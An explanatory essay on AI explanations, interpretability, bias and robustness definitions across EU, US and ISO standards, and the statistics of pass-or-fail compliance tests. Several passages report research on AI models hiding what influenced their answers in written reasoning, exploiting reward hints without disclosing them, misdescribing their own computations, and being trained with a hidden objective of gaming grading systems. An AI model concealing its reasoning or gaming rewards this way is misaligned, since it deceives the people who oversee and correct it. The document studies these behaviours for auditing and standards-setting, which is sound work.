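People can understand and like an explanation that has little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. The test replaced the classifier's trained parameters with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. A map that reflects the model should change completely. Maps from some popular methods changed very little, which means they mostly traced the edges of objects in the image. A doctor might be reassured when such a map of an X-ray shows the outline of a lung, even though the map would look much the same for a classifier that had learned nothing about lungs.

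Language models can explain themselves in words, and reasoning models write out a chain of steps before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these steps disclose what influenced the answer. The researchers, at Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint:

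disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

The published rates also adjust for models that switch answers by chance. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the disclosure rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. The researchers trained other models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. These models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, yet in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

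Both models are old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful, because a standard could specify it and any laboratory could repeat it. However, it covers only influences that the testers planted, and a model hardly needs written reasoning to copy a hinted answer. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning is more revealing when a task is too hard to do without it. An auditor should therefore not assume that a disclosure rate measured on easy questions also applies to long tasks.

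For a recruitment chatbot, the hint could be an applicant's name. If changing the name changes the decision but the written reasons mention only experience, the explanation fails and also hides a bias. Under the draft of TS 6254, the stated experience might still count as a justification. That is a good reason for a standard to require rationales whenever people rely on an explanation to detect discrimination.

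### Measuring the inside of a network

Researchers can use mechanistic interpretability to check a model's explanation of how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the standard method taught in schools, which was not how it had done the sum.

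Methods for looking inside a model have their own problems with fidelity and stability. A single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the model's activity into "features" that ideally each stand for one concept, such as nursing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and found that they shared only about 30% of their features. Two laboratories that followed the same procedure could therefore produce very different lists of what the model represents, and although both might be useful, neither would be complete.

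Fidelity is also limited. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the companion to the study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues replaced parts of a language model with components that are easier to understand. The resulting model chose the same next word as the original about half the time. When they analyse a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the two models match exactly, but these corrections are unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples, such as the sum, are not typical.

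Marks, Treutlein and colleagues came closer to an application-grounded test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automated systems that grade AI answers, then asked four teams to discover this hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions as a customer would, failed. Such a test measures usefulness better than a count of features does, because the researchers knew the right answer and the auditors did not. But the successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the experiment supports giving auditors wide access more clearly than it supports any one technique for examining a network.

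### Testing instead of explaining

The usual argument for NIST's suggestion that testing and transparency might make interpretability techniques less necessary comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it worked. Similarly, results for nurses, broken down by type of document and group of applicants, would help the hospital manager more than a diagram of the network, and laboratories have better methods for producing those results than for producing the diagram. The experiments on apartment prices strengthen the argument because they suggest that a rule requiring visible formulas could make human supervision worse.

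Testing works less well against faults that nobody thinks to look for. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) describes one. A model trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, but using the model to decide whom to send home could have killed people. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the model's accuracy. Researchers found the fault because one of their models was a list of rules that a person could read. A test can confirm such a fault once someone suspects it, so a readable model is most valuable for suggesting what to test.

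Group test results also do little to help an individual contest a decision. A rejected nurse who learns that the tool is right about 80% of applicants still does not know whether it was right about her. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues that people who do not know why a decision went against them cannot challenge errors or discrimination. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for explanations under Article 86 to enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

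Testing can still provide some of what she needs. The Court of Justice accepted that it could be appropriate to tell people how different data would have changed the result, and a deployer can find this out by changing one detail and running the system again, without examining the network's internals. The answer is also a rationale, because it is based on what affects the actual system. The method has limits, since several different changes might each have reversed the decision, and some altered CVs would be unlike any the tool was trained on. But the hospital could remove the career break from the nurse's CV and score it again. If her score rises from 54 to 61, she knows that the break kept her off the shortlist, and she has evidence to use if she complains of discrimination.

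## Making definitions agree across standards bodies and countries

A provider that sells the CV tool in several countries will find the words "unbiased", "robust", "safe" and "interpretable" in each country's rules, but would like to test the tool only once. Whether one test is enough depends on what those countries have agreed. They may use the same word for the same concept. If their concepts differ, someone can draw up a crosswalk, a table that maps the terms or requirements of one framework onto those of another. A country may also accept another country's test results.

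Countries can reach one of these kinds of agreement without the others. Two countries could both define bias as unequal selection rates and still distrust each other's laboratories. They could also both accept that a selection-rate ratio of 0.53 was measured correctly, although one treats anything below 0.8 as evidence of bias and the other sets no limit. NIST is describing this last situation when it writes of "regulatory interoperability". If countries share concepts, metrics and practices, companies can move between markets more easily even where the laws differ.

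### One concept per term

Terminologists start from concepts rather than words. The European Commission's *Terminology* page describes how staff identify a concept, gather evidence from EU texts, standards and experts, and draft a definition before looking for equivalent terms in other languages. The order matters because languages divide concepts differently. German uses *Sicherheit* for both safety and security, so a list of translated words would merge two properties that engineers test separately.

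The two main rules in terminology standards are that each term should stand for one concept within a field, and that a definition should be able to replace its term in a sentence. Guide 51's definition of safety passes the replacement test. "The hospital checked the cart's safety" becomes "the hospital checked the cart's freedom from risk which is not tolerable", which is clumsy but means the same. The test exposes definitions that are circular or contain a requirement.

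A vocabulary is relatively easy to share because adopting it doesn't require anyone to change a product. CEN-CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) as a European standard "without any modification", and the standards bodies of 34 countries must implement it. But people can still write new definitions, and ISO/IEC itself later defined explainability differently in TS 6254.

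### The EU-US list

The European Union and the United States tried to agree on terms directly. According to *The US-EU Trade and Technology Council's Joint AI Roadmap* (2022), they wanted a shared understanding of key terms, including bias, robustness, safety and interpretability, so that their separate policies could work together. They were not trying to harmonise regulation.

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council published the first edition of its list on 31 May 2023, according to the *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, a US government agency, which quotes the list's definition of accountability. The list has 65 terms, with columns for a European definition, an American one and the final text. The experts left out 41 other terms, including "risk", "harm" and "artificial intelligence", because lawmakers or other institutions were still settling their definitions.

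| Term | European column | US column | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Repeatable errors that create unfair outcomes, such as favouring an arbitrary group | Systematic error; if unwanted, it favours privileged groups over unprivileged ones | Merges the two |
| Robustness | Technical and social robustness | Maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances | Merges the two |
| Safety | Reducing the risk of accidents from machine learning | Not endangering life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | US column, unchanged |

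The column headings are somewhat misleading. The "European" entry on safety quotes Amodei and colleagues, who worked mostly at American companies and universities, while the "US" entry comes from ISO/IEC TS 5723. The experts on each side chose which documents to quote, and their choices do not always reflect a difference between European and American law.

The merged definition of bias fails the replacement test because the term is "AI (or algorithmic) bias", but the definition begins "Harmful AI bias describes" and so covers only part of what the term names. The list also has a separate entry for "harmful bias", which deals largely with people's conscious and unconscious attitudes, so it defines harmful bias twice. The merged text keeps the word "errors" from both sources, so Facebook could argue that its delivery of job advertisements was not biased as long as its predictions were accurate.

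For robustness, the experts combined two properties that call for different evidence. Technical robustness is the ability to maintain performance. Social robustness means ensuring that a system "duly takes into account" the context and environment in which it operates. Social robustness is a useful idea, because the CV tool could read every scanned form perfectly and still judge nurses by the standards of accounting firms. But the definition includes none of the four parts that Freiesleben and Grote require of a robustness claim. Two laboratories that agree accuracy drops by three points on scanned forms could still disagree about whether the tool "duly takes into account" the context of a hospital.

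An assessor could check social robustness indirectly, for instance by asking whether the provider had visited a ward and consulted the people who use the shortlists. This would assess the provider's process, so the result would differ in kind from that of a performance test. Since the list uses a single word for both, a certificate stating that a tool is "robust" would not show which check the tool had passed. Two separate terms would have been easier to test. The final text also describes robustness as crucial to preventing unintentional harm, which brings it close to safety.

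To define safety, the experts chose the ISO/IEC wording and dropped a definition based on accidents. The ISO/IEC wording can include deliberate misuse, which the accident definition excluded. But the accident definition listed causes of accidents, such as giving a system the wrong objective, so engineers at least knew where to look. Under the ISO/IEC wording, AI systems "should not" endanger people. This is a requirement rather than a definition, and it cannot replace the word "safety" in a sentence.

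Interpretability has no entry, although the roadmap had named it. The word "interpretable" appears only in the description of trustworthy AI. The trustworthiness terms instead include "opacity", which applies when a system's processes, functions, output or behaviour are "unavailable or incomprehensible to all stakeholders". This definition combines the closed box and the opaque box, which are separate in the draft of TS 6254. Read literally, "to all stakeholders" also means that the CV tool is not opaque if one of the provider's engineers understands it, even if the hospital manager and a rejected nurse do not.

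The European column more usefully distinguished between knowing how a system works as a whole, knowing how programmers turned the algorithm into code, and knowing how the program ran in a particular case. A rejected nurse mainly needs to know about her own case. The final text leaves this distinction out.

### What the second edition changed

The council released the second edition in April 2024 after a meeting in Leuven (Nextgov, *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance*, 2024). After receiving 34 sets of comments, the experts amended 24 terms and added 13, including four from the list of postponed terms.

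The definition of bias improved most. In the second edition, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council defines bias neutrally, as an AI system's differential treatment of groups, and harmful bias as bias with negative effects such as unfair or discriminatory outcomes. The neutral definition is close to ISO/IEC's "systematic difference in treatment". Under it, Facebook's delivery of job advertisements is biased whether or not its predictions are accurate, and people can argue separately about whether the bias is harmful.

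The new definition of discrimination is less successful. Under the European column of the first edition, people in comparable situations should not be treated less favourably because of a characteristic such as sex, ethnic origin or disability. The second edition defines discrimination as differential treatment based on factors such as ethnicity, culture or religion. It omits both the comparable situation and the disadvantage. If the hospital's chatbot suggested kosher meals to patients who had said they were Jewish, that would be discrimination under the new wording, but hardly under the old European one.

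The definition of opacity now also covers the origin of datasets, but it still requires a feature to be hidden from or incomprehensible to "all stakeholders". Robustness and safety kept their 2023 wording, interpretability still has no entry, and "risk" and "harm" remain undefined. The experts took the lack of comments on 24 of the original terms as evidence of an emerging consensus. This is weak evidence, since people may have stayed silent because they had no time or did not expect to use the list.

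### What a crosswalk can and cannot do

Where two frameworks already exist, a crosswalk is quicker than a new common definition. One between NIST's 2023 framework and the EU's AI Act might begin like this:

| NIST characteristic | AI Act | What the match leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful bias managed | Article 10 | Article 10 concerns data; NIST also includes bias from institutions and from the way people think |
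| Robustness | Article 15 | Article 15 adds feedback loops in systems that keep learning |
| Safety | Article 9, on risk management | Article 9 includes fundamental rights; NIST's definition of safety does not |
| Interpretability | Article 13 | Little, since both concern what users can make of the output |

The last column matters most because a table that only paired the terms would imply that a provider with evidence of safety under NIST's framework had also met Article 9's requirements, when it might not have examined discrimination. A good crosswalk therefore shows whether each concept matches its counterpart, is broader or narrower, or only overlaps with it.

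Crosswalks also multiply. To link n frameworks directly, people need one for every pair:

number of crosswalks = n × (n − 1) / 2

Comparing ten frameworks directly takes 45 crosswalks, one for each pair, and revising one framework can make nine of them out of date. Mapping all ten to one international standard would take only ten crosswalks. Combining existing crosswalks to compare two frameworks can mislead. If one framework's "safety" overlaps with another's "reliability", which overlaps with a third's "accuracy", safety in the first and accuracy in the third may still have nothing in common.

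NIST considers international standards more efficient, more durable and more acceptable across borders than collections of crosswalks. But it says they usually take much longer to produce, and it expects crosswalks to remain useful in the meantime.

### Why Europe did not simply adopt the international standards

Europe adopted ISO/IEC's vocabulary unchanged and could in principle have done the same with the rest of its AI standards, but *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains why this would not have been enough. The main problem, according to the brief, is the meaning of risk.

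ISO's general risk management standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are normally those of the organisation using the standard. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, much as Guide 51 does, and covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose the hospital worries that rejected nurses will sue it for discrimination. It can buy insurance, which reduces the risk to its own finances but leaves the nurses as likely to suffer discrimination as before. A risk manager could therefore follow ISO 31000 competently and do nothing about the risk that the AI Act addresses.

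The JRC's second objection is that the international documents mostly concern organisations, whereas the Act regulates products. A company can have a sound management system and still sell a tool that performs badly on scanned CVs. The JRC adds that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of compliance with the law, and that existing international standards did not cover many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI.

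ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, requires organisations to assess how their systems could affect individuals and societies. The contrast between organisations and people is therefore less sharp than the brief suggests, although the objection about products still applies.

The JRC thinks European standards could build on ISO/IEC's existing work on transparency and robustness, refer to some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, and use general international guidance on conformity assessment. For risk management, it recommends looking at European product-safety standards and adding fundamental rights. When it gave this advice, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 had listed 37 standardisation activities, some of them adoptions of international documents. The JRC expected a smaller group, written mainly in Europe, to contain most of the general requirements.

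This approach may require a provider to produce one set of evidence for Europe and another for countries that rely on ISO/IEC standards. To avoid such duplication, the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade encourages governments to use international standards, except where those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Protecting people's safety is such an aim, and a standard that lets the hospital deal with discrimination by insuring itself would be a poor way to achieve it.

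The European standards also have to agree with one another. A planned CEN-CENELEC technical report, *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, is meant to explain how they fit together and outline their key terms. It will contain no requirements.

### "Unbiased" as politically neutral

The widest gap between Europe and the United States now concerns the word "unbiased". In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers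 in favour of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

In 2023, American experts used unconscious bias to explain harmful bias in the US column of the EU-US list. Two years later, the White House order listed unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that count as DEI when incorporated into a model, and it treated DEI as a form of bias.

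Non-discrimination in the European sense concerns how a system treats people, while ideological neutrality concerns how it treats ideas. A chatbot could give balanced answers about every political party and still rank nurses with foreign qualifications too low, or it could rank nurses fairly but write more persuasive speeches for one party than for another.

The two meanings overlap. The order also counts discrimination based on race or sex as part of DEI, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds of political opinion. They differ more over disparate impact, which the order does not address and EU law treats as discrimination unless it is justified.

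They could also conflict over remedies. Suppose a developer finds that its model nearly always describes nurses as women and adjusts it to vary their sex. A European assessor might welcome the change for reducing stereotyping, while a US agency might regard it as the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" condemned in the order, especially if the adjustment also changed the sex of historical figures, one of the order's examples.

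*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, explains how agencies should apply the principles. Agencies must put them into new contracts for language models. At a minimum, they must ask the vendor for an acceptable-use policy; a summary document about the model, system or data; resources for users; and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask for results of bias evaluations, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics.

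Suppose an evaluator asks a model for 100 speeches in favour of various policies and 100 against them, and it refuses 4 of the first group and 14 of the second. The gap in refusal rates is 10 percentage points, calculated the same way as a gap in shortlisting rates. The method resembles the counterfactual prompts that ISO/IEC recommend, except that the evaluator changes a political position instead of a name. Europe and the United States could therefore share a standard for paired-prompt testing even if they disagree about what to vary and which gaps matter.

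The two principles can also conflict. If one party claims that unemployment rose last year and another that it fell, equal support for both would be neutral but untruthful. An evaluator would have to separate questions of fact from questions of value before measuring neutrality, and people often disagree about which are which. OMB sets no metric or threshold. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. European providers will also be free to choose their own metrics and tolerances if the draft standard on bias keeps its present form.

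OMB's guidance has limits that reduce the conflict with technical standards. It covers what agencies buy and does not regulate private use. National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the guidance to them where practicable. The guidance also excludes agencies' work on general metrics, methods and standards for testing AI, so it does not require NIST to adopt this meaning of "unbiased" in its measurement work. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

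Agencies may also ask vendors to disclose changes made to comply with another government's regulations, such as adjustments to a model to satisfy the AI Act. These changes would still be allowed, but some vendors may prefer to keep a separate American version. Test results for the European version would then not automatically apply to the American one.

Agencies have since begun to turn the policy into purchasing rules. In August 2026 Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies were objecting to parts of a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency. Their concerns included the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then issued a version that incorporated some public comments, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy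 for new contracts*). Its effective date was 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Later that month the Pentagon gave its own buyers guidance in support of the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### Testing the same model in several countries

Countries that disagree about which results are acceptable may still want to trust each other's measurements. In established fields, accreditation bodies assess laboratories against a common standard, ISO/IEC 17025, and recognise one another's accreditations. A manufacturer can then often use one test report in several countries. This requires laboratories to share a method and know how uncertain their results are.

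Government institutes have begun to find out how far AI testing is from agreement across countries. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024, brings together testing bodies from the EU and countries including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the United Kingdom. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

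For the network's first joint exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its academic knowledge, how well it worked in several languages, and how often it made things up when it was supposed to rely on a given text. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, as could techniques for making a model run more efficiently. Two institutes may therefore think they are testing the same model when one is using a compressed copy.

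Chance makes such differences harder to interpret. If one institute measures 86% accuracy and another 83%, each on its own random sample of 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to 6.2 points, so the two results are compatible. If both used the same 1,000 questions, a three-point gap would be more likely to come from differences in the method or the copy of the model. An agreement to accept foreign results would need to specify how large a difference counts as a disagreement.

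*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second exercise, which Singapore led in February 2025. The participants tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Both people and a judge model assessed the answers.

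The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the judge model compared with human reviewers. The variation in the judge's reliability is more serious for mutual acceptance, because a difference between a model's scores in French and Telugu could come from the judge rather than the model being tested. The participants concluded that testers need translations adapted to the local culture, better-tested instructions for judge models and clearer guidelines for human reviewers.

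Even a perfect translation may not preserve what a test measures. For example, buying cannabis is a crime in Singapore but legal for adults in Canada. If both countries count helpful advice on buying it as a failure, the Canadian failure rate will include answers that broke no law. If each country applies its own law, their failure rates will measure different things under the same name.

The third exercise, in 2025, extended the work to agents. Singapore led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led tests of cybersecurity. The participants focused on problems of method rather than on the models' scores. This was sensible because an agent test involves many choices, such as which tools the agent has and how many attempts it gets.

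None of these exercises obliged a country to accept another's results, but they show what a laboratory would have to send abroad with a score: the exact model version and settings, the prompts and their translations, the judge's instructions, and a sample of answers that people have labelled in each language. With these, the receiving country could repeat part of the test and apply its own threshold to the result.

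## From a definition to a pass-or-fail test

A country can apply its own threshold to a foreign test score, but a threshold alone is rarely enough to determine whether a system complies. Suppose a hospital's purchasing rules require a classifier that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays to have "at least 90% accuracy". One laboratory could pass and another fail the same classifier without either making a mistake, because they might test it on different patients, count different errors or account for chance differently.

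### Nine parts of a testable requirement

To prevent this, whoever writes the requirement has to settle nine things:

| Part | For the tuberculosis classifier | What can happen if it is left open |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Safety: the classifier seldom misses a sick patient | The provider reports a different strength, such as speed |
| Intended use | Deciding who gets a laboratory test, with no radiologist reading the other X-rays | The provider assumes that a doctor will catch the mistakes |
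| Population | Adults who attend the hospital's chest clinic | The test uses patients with advanced disease, which is easier to see |
| Test conditions | Images from the hospital's own machines; the version and settings on sale | The test uses clean images from a research collection |
| Metric | True-positive rate, the share of tuberculosis cases detected | If 1% of patients are sick, a classifier that never finds anyone is 99% accurate |
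| Threshold | 90% | Nobody can pass or fail |
| Sample | A minimum number of cases, chosen at random and new to the provider | The provider picks the cases |
| Uncertainty | A one-sided 95% confidence bound | 9 cases out of 10 look as convincing as 900 out of 1,000 |
| Decision rule | The classifier passes if the lower bound is at least 90% | Each side counts the doubt in its own favour |

One such requirement is rarely enough. A classifier that flagged every patient would detect every case, so the hospital also needs a limit on false alarms.

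The intended use affects most of the other rows. If a radiologist also read every X-ray, a case the system missed would do less harm and the hospital might accept a lower threshold. Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI) advises evaluators to identify a system's risks first, then match the extent of testing and the thresholds to those risks.

### 92% of 400 cases

Suppose the laboratory tests the classifier on X-rays of 400 people with tuberculosis and it detects 368 of them, or 92%. That is above the threshold, but another 400 patients would give a slightly different figure. A common approximation for the lower bound is

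lower bound = p − 1.645 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed rate and n is the number of cases. The factor 1.645 cuts off the last 5% of the standard bell curve. For 400 cases the bound is 0.92 − 0.022, or 89.8%. The true rate could therefore be just under 90%, and the provider has not shown compliance. If the classifier detects 920 of 1,000 cases, the rate is still 92% but the bound rises to 90.6%, and it passes.

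The first result reverses if an authority has to prove that the classifier falls short. The authority would need an upper bound below 90%, but the upper bound for 368 cases out of 400 is 94.2%.

| Cases detected | Lower and upper bounds | Provider must prove at least 90% | Authority must prove less than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% of 400 | 89.8% and 94.2% | Fail | Pass |
| 92% of 1,000 | 90.6% and 93.4% | Pass | Pass |
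| 88% of 400 | 85.3% and 90.7% | Fail | Pass |
| 88% of 1,000 | 86.3% and 89.7% | Fail | Fail |

A small sample helps the side without the burden of proof. Providers therefore have a reason to test more if they must prove compliance, and as little as possible if someone else must prove that they don't comply. Putting the burden on the provider seems right for tuberculosis, which spreads if doctors miss it, but patients may then wait longer for a classifier that is better than what they have now.

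A third rule ignores uncertainty and compares 92% with 90% directly. It is easy to apply, but with 400 cases a classifier whose true rate is 89% would pass more than a quarter of the time.

A standard also has to name the formula for the bound, because the choice can change the decision. Wilson's formula, which statisticians generally prefer for proportions, gives 89.5% for 400 cases and 90.5% for 1,000, which lead to the same two decisions. But if the classifier detects 506 of 550 cases, again 92%, the simple formula gives 90.1% and Wilson's gives 89.9%.

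Providers will also want to know how likely a good product is to fail. A classifier with a true rate of 92% would pass the 400-case test slightly less than half the time, and the 1,000-case test about three quarters of the time. It would need a test with about 1,700 cases to pass nine times out of ten. If one clinic patient in 100 has tuberculosis, finding that many cases means X-raying about 170,000 patients. A classifier with a true rate of 95% would pass even the 400-case test more than 99% of the time.

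A classifier can pass overall even when there is too little evidence about smaller groups. If only 100 of the 1,000 cases are migrants and the classifier detects 92 of them, the lower bound for migrants is 87.5%. A committee that wants the 90% requirement to hold for each group must also set a minimum sample size for each group.

The rule must also limit the number of attempts. A classifier that detects exactly 90% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the provider can take ten independent tests and submit the best result, the chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

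### The same model at 100% and 70%

A larger sample makes a result more certain only for the conditions tested. For example, a language model might score 100% on a reasoning benchmark when its developer adapts the test setup to it, but only 70% with the standard setup.

If a contract required 80% on the benchmark without specifying the setup, one side could cite a correct score that passes and the other a correct score that fails. The setup can also change which model ranks higher. If a rival model scored 75% with the standard setup, it would beat the first model under the same conditions, but a buyer who compared that 75% with the first model's 100% would choose the first model.

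The standard setup is better for comparing models, but the adapted one may be a better guide for a customer who will use the model with similar software around it. A requirement meant for comparison should therefore name one setup for all models, while a requirement for a particular product should name the setup its users will have.

Users also introduce conditions that a test may not cover. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) uses "reality gap" for the difference between a model's performance in optimised test conditions and the outcomes it produces with real people in real settings. When testing in the real setting would be too dangerous or difficult, evaluators can use a proxy scenario that keeps the features they believe are relevant. For example, the hospital could have staff use the tuberculosis classifier on old X-rays during a normal shift. This would show whether tired staff ignore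 its warnings, but only if the evaluators thought to include tiredness in the scenario. NIST's list of open questions in AI measurement includes whether evaluations generalise to real-world settings.

### Testing as one kind of evaluation

A check that settles all nine parts comes close to what NIST calls a test. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) uses "evaluation" as the general term for determining, by a clear and documented method, whether or how far something meets stated criteria. Methods of evaluation include interviews, surveys and testing, which follows a procedure strict enough to be repeatable.

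Verification checks whether a product matches its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. The provider of the CV tool could verify that it produces a score between 0 and 100 for every typed CV. To validate it for the hospital, someone would have to know how the hospital hires nurses. A tool designed for accounting firms could pass verification but fail validation for the hospital, even if its code had no faults.

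NIST warns that some requirements cannot be made specific enough to test or verify. "The chatbot never gives harmful medical advice" is probably one, because nobody can list every question or every circumstance that would make an answer harmful. NIST also thinks certain characteristics of systems based on large language models are probably impossible to establish with complete certainty. A committee could instead require that fewer than one in 1,000 answers to a stated set of questions break stated rules. A laboratory can test that requirement, but it is narrower than the original, and someone still has to judge whether it is a valid substitute.

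NIST also points out that developers understand the model but rarely know how resellers and customers use it, while users know their own needs but often lack the developers' technical insight. For the tuberculosis classifier, the provider and the hospital would have to fill in the table together, because the provider knows the version and its settings and the hospital knows its patients and machines.

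The planned standard will not supply the missing tests. On 30 July 2026, NIST still listed it as an outline and described its scope as a general framework that does not focus on specific methods. NIST wants it to work alongside ISO/IEC's AI testing standards, including the 42119 series, which has separate parts for an overview of AI testing, verification and validation, and red-teaming.

### Designing an assessment with TEVV-Athlon

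In August 2026 NIST published NIST AI 200-2, a draft method for designing assessments, and invited comments until 6 October. An organisation that follows the method produces a "TEVV-Athlon", an assessment made up of Events and Tools (NIST, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, 2026). The Events and Tools produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

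Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. For the hospital and its CV tool, they might work like this:

1. **Articulate and organise.** The hospital states what it needs to know, such as whether the tool overlooks good nurses who have taken career breaks.
2. **Define and construct.** It decides what to measure and how. It might plan to score past applications with and without the breaks, and to watch managers use the shortlists.
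3. **Apply and measure.** It carries out the plan and collects the data.
4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** It works out what the results mean for the decision to use the tool, and what they leave uncertain.

The draft doesn't list any tests that every system must pass. According to Marks, NIST cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A provider that tunes its tool to a known benchmark may raise the score without improving the tool. NIST therefore recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including tests in real settings.

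Marks, a risk consultant, thinks this flexibility is part of the method's value. In his experience, organisations can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without showing they assessed the right risk. He would ask what the evaluators were trying to find out, why they chose those measurements, what assumptions or limits affected the results, and what they did not test.

His argument is convincing for a hospital deciding whether to use a particular tool. But a regulator needs comparable results, which two hospitals might not produce even if each designed a sensible assessment of the same tool. A committee setting standards for recruitment could use the first two stages to agree on the nine parts of a requirement and then fix them for everyone. It could keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly to limit the effect of Goodhart's law.

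### Why so many standards prescribe process

Most AI standards require an organisation to assess risks, keep records, assign responsibilities and test its systems, but let it choose the metrics and thresholds.

Committees have reasons besides the lack of mature metrics to write process standards. One process standard can cover a CV tool, a tuberculosis classifier and a linen cart, whereas each would need its own detection rate or failure rate. A process standard also stays useful longer, because "compare the groups before release" still makes sense after the technology has changed. A good process can also reveal problems that no test in the standard covers. For example, a provider that has to investigate complaints may learn about badly scanned forms before any committee thinks of them.

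The case against is that a good process does not guarantee a good product. In one example under EU product law, the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland had certified the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant maker, for more than a decade when French inspectors discovered in 2010 that PIP was filling implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an inspection body in this position had no general duty to examine the products or make unannounced visits, though it had to act on evidence that something might be wrong. The case is extreme because PIP was deliberately deceiving its inspectors, but testing implants taken from a warehouse could have exposed the fraud much earlier.

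Process standards can also burden small companies with paperwork and, like the draft standard on bias, give buyers little to compare.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and Lai, 2026) reports that few resources for evaluating AI address both how a system is developed and used and the outcomes it produces. It presents a framework for independent assessors that covers both. The researchers interviewed six experts and applied the framework to a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and a tool for allocating housing resources at a public agency, where they found problems specific to each system. These two cases and six interviews are early evidence that assessors can use the framework, but they do not show that using it improves systems.

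The two kinds of standard work best together. A process standard could require every provider to use a common test method and publish the results, even before anyone agrees on a minimum score. Buyers could then compare products, and a committee would have data to set the minimum later.

### How Europe turns a standard into a presumption

CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission reviews whether each standard reflects the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. European law then requires authorities to presume that a system which complies with the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity.

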